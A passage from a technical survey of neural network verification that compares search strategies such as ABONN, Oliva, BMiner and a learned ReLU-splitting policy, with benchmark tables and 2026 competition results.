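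ABONN examined five cases, and the basic solver would have examined seven. If the candidate had been another false alarm, ABONN would have searched the first half next, because the second half's score would have dropped to about 0.37 and its bonus to 0.21, while the first half's bonus would have risen to 0.36.

Where SafeCV plays at random from a new node, ABONN computes a bound, so a single visit can settle a whole region of inputs.

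### Results on 552 problems

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems with L∞ distance, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. The two baselines were α,β-CROWN and a breadth-first solver that uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing ReLUs as ABONN. They chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the breadth-first solver.

| Network | ReLUs | Problems | Breadth-first, solved | α,β-CROWN, solved | ABONN, solved |
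|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 512 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, four layers | 1,024 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 4,852 | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

ABONN solved five fewer problems than the breadth-first solver on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it solved 248 to the breadth-first solver's 76. ABONN's lead over α,β-CROWN is harder to interpret, because the tests ran on an eight-core processor and α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors.

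The size of the speedup is also unclear. The paper's abstract gives maximum speedups of 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, but its results section gives around 20 to 80 times on CIFAR-10.

Fukuda and colleagues compare safe and unsafe problems only in plots for two networks and give no separate speedup figures. On the two-layer MNIST network, ABONN's times were less spread out than the baseline's on unsafe problems and almost the same on safe ones. On the deep CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was much faster on unsafe problems, many of which took the baseline the full 1,000 seconds.

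ABONN was also faster on safe problems for that network, which is surprising. To prove a problem safe, a solver must split every case with a negative limit. If the choice of which ReLU to split depends only on which ReLUs are already fixed, as in ABONN's published algorithm, the solver ends up with the same cases regardless of the order in which it explores them. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that their search somehow led to better choices of ReLU but leave the question to future work.

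### Oliva: greedy and randomised search

An overlapping team developed Oliva, which uses the same score without Monte Carlo tree search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) criticises ABONN for exploring the tree by a fixed policy. If the score is misleading on some problem, ABONN makes the same mistake on every run.

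Oliva has two versions. The greedy one always follows the higher score. The other uses simulated annealing, a method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later. At each fork it computes

exp((lower score − higher score)/T),

where the temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. With this probability it picks one of the two branches by a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the higher score. For the scores 0.467 and 0.491 from the ABONN example, the chance of taking the lower-scoring branch is 49% at the start, 31% after 300 rounds and about 1% after 500. A settled branch has a score of −∞, so the program never goes back to it.

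Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 690 problems from similar networks, again with 1,000 seconds per problem and no graphics processor. The greedy version solved 539 and the annealing version 510, compared with 343 for NeuralSAT, 307 for α,β-CROWN and 276 for the breadth-first solver. The greedy version's policy is as fixed as ABONN's, so its lead suggests that a fixed policy isn't a serious handicap in general.

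An advantage of the annealing version of Oliva is that a second run can succeed where the first failed. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ABONN on 34 unsafe problems. On many of the harder ones, repeated runs of Oliva found an adversarial example and ABONN did not. Repeated runs take more computing time than a single run, but on one problem ABONN still found nothing when the researchers let it run past the limit.

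The median speedup over the breadth-first solver was about 2.2 for both versions, and the maximum was 81. On unsafe problems that both programs solved, the greedy version's median speedup was about 2.5 on the base CIFAR-10 network, and Oliva's was around 3 on the deep one. On safe problems, Oliva took about as long as the breadth-first solver, as expected if search order makes no difference to a proof. On at least one MNIST problem, the greedy version took about 50 times as long as the breadth-first solver, although Zhang and colleagues say that Oliva shouldn't be much slower even when it finds no adversarial example.

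A quick attack might have solved some of the unsafe problems without any branch and bound. Many of the unsafe problems were probably not trivial, since NeuralSAT began with a random attack and still solved far fewer problems than Oliva. But neither the ABONN paper nor the Oliva paper compares its program with a gradient attack such as PGD run on its own.

### Fewer bound calculations for safe problems

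*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a program that reduces the number of cases for which the solver computes bounds on safe problems. Along a path from the root, the lower bound on the margin usually rises with each split until it becomes positive. A standard solver computes this bound after every split, whereas BMiner fixes several ReLUs at once and skips the computations in between.

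Suppose the limit first becomes positive after 20 splits. One version of BMiner tries depths that grow quickly, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last two until it finds depth 20. That takes about ten calculations instead of 20. The solver still has to settle the cases that branch off along the way, so the total saving is smaller. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, BMiner cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

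The limit sometimes falls along a path. Ren and colleagues examined α,β-CROWN's search trees and found that it never fell on 72% of paths for one network and on at least 97% for the other four. On the remaining paths, BMiner may jump too far and split more than necessary, but a positive limit still proves the case it covers.

### Learning which ReLU to split

Swisa and Katz trained a policy to choose which ReLU to split on. They assumed a user has many questions about the same network, such as whether it is robust around each of hundreds of inputs, so experience with some can speed up the rest. They built the policy into Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

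The state describes the current case by giving each ReLU's input limits, its status (on, off or undecided) and its scores from three hand-written rules. It also includes the number of undecided ReLUs, the depth in the tree and the number of splits so far. An action picks an undecided ReLU and sets it to on or off. A good action quickly closes a branch or leads to a counterexample.

The policy uses deep Q-learning, as RLAB does. After an action with reward r, training moves the estimate of that action's total future reward towards

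r + γ · (estimated value of the best next action),

where γ sets the weight of later rewards. The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so one network picks the best next action and a second one estimates its value. Learning purely by trial and error would take a long time. Swisa and Katz therefore add demonstrations, which are recorded choices by an expert, and penalise the network during training for preferring other actions. They trained on about 5% of the queries.

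The table compares the trained policy with three hand-written rules. Polarity picks the ReLU whose input range is most evenly balanced around zero. BaBSR estimates how much each split would tighten the bounds. Pseudo-Impact favours ReLUs whose earlier splits helped most.

| Rule | Safety queries solved, of 170 | Average seconds | Average iterations | Robustness queries solved, of 2,970 | Average seconds | Average iterations |
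|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 147 | 693 | 839,000 | 2,848 | 328 | 236,000 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 795,000 | 2,826 | 349 | 223,000 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 779,000 | 2,794 | 377 | 266,000 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 | 1,184,000 | 2,407 | 750 | 733,000 |

The trained policy solved the most queries in both tests. It took 5.9% to 56.2% less time than the hand-written rules, but the largest reductions were relative to Pseudo-Impact, by far the weakest rule. It took 10% less time than Polarity on safety queries and 6% less on robustness queries.

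The paper's abstract also reports a substantial reduction in iterations. This is true compared with Pseudo-Impact, but the policy needed over 5% more iterations than Polarity in both tests, so its advantage over Polarity must come from faster iterations.

Even with the trained policy, Marabou timed out on 23 of the 170 safety queries, with each timeout counted as one hour. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases in the 2026 competition, many in about two seconds. The two sets of queries may differ, and α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor. Still, the gap is so large that bounds and hardware probably matter much more on these networks than a slightly better choice of which ReLU to split.

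A solver can also choose better splits without training. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use lookahead, which tries out possible splits before committing to one. With lookahead added, Marabou and α,β-CROWN ran consistently faster and solved up to 57% more problems. Lookahead needs no earlier queries on the same network. Swisa and Katz tested their policy only on ACAS Xu and leave its transfer to other kinds of network for future work.

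### Why a bad choice can't produce a false proof

A proof by branch and bound is valid if the bounds are correct and the final cases cover every possibility. Neither condition depends on how the solver chose its cases. An undecided ReLU is either on or off, so splitting it covers every possibility even if a better choice was available. Zhang and colleagues use these conditions to prove that ordinary branch and bound is sound, and the same proof applies to Oliva.

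At radius 0.16 in the two-input network, for example, the worse order of splits takes three cases instead of two, but both proofs are correct. In ABONN, each parent takes the higher of its children's scores, so the root's score becomes −∞ only when every final case scores −∞. A misleading score can delay the proof, but it can't make an open case count as closed.

The solver also remains complete, because in the worst case it can still fix every ReLU. But a bad policy may create so many cases that the solver runs out of time and returns "unknown".

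All this holds only if the solver never relies on the policy to determine whether a case is safe. If it skipped cases that a trained network classified as safe, a misclassification could produce a false proof.

### Searching over inputs and searching over cases

SafeCV and ABONN both grow a tree and use the upper-confidence rule to decide where to continue, but their trees have different kinds of nodes.

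| | SafeCV | ABONN |
|---|---|---|
| A node | one altered picture | all inputs in the region that match a pattern of fixed ReLUs |
| A move | changes some pixels | fixes one more ReLU as on or off |
| Value of a node | average reward of sampled plays | score based on a bound |
| If the search finds nothing | the region may still be unsafe | once every case is closed, the region is safe |

The ReLU cases cover every input, so they don't need the Lipschitz constant that DeepGame used to cover the inputs between its grid points. The smallest network in ABONN's tests can have up to 2^512 cases, but one positive bound near the root of the tree can settle most of them at once.

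Searching over cases also has disadvantages. Every visit requires a bound calculation, which takes much longer than running the network once, and unlike black-box attacks such as SafeCV, the program needs the network's weights.

### ACT in the 2026 competition

The solver ACT draws on ABONN, Oliva and BMiner for its search design. Its team, Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui, co-wrote the papers on all three. ACT came tenth of thirteen in the 2026 competition, with 650.3 points, just over a quarter of α,β-CROWN's score.

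Part of the gap comes from ACT covering fewer benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues count 12 for ACT and 24 for α,β-CROWN. Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so even perfect results on all 12 would have put ACT fifth.

ACT also received ten penalties. Seven were on unsafe cases in the dist-shift benchmark, where it either reported "safe" or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The other three were on ACAS Xu, and at least two must have been for cases that other solvers proved safe. Search order can't cause such errors, so the fault must be elsewhere in the program. Without the penalties, ACT would have come ninth. Its only first place, on the vision transformers, depends on the 200 "safe" verdicts that no other tool could fully confirm.

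The search favours cases likely to contain adversarial examples, so ACT's results on unsafe cases are the most relevant here. They are mixed. On ACAS Xu, ACT refuted 46 cases and SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, refuted 38. On the CIFAR-100 residual networks, ACT refuted 14 and SuperSimple 33. A quick gradient attack may therefore find more adversarial examples in large image networks than a well-ordered search over cases.

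ACT's rank can't show whether tree search helps, because ACT differs from the other solvers in its bounds and code as well as its search. Fukuda and colleagues' comparison with the breadth-first solver is better evidence, because the two programs it compares share their bounds and rule for choosing ReLUs.
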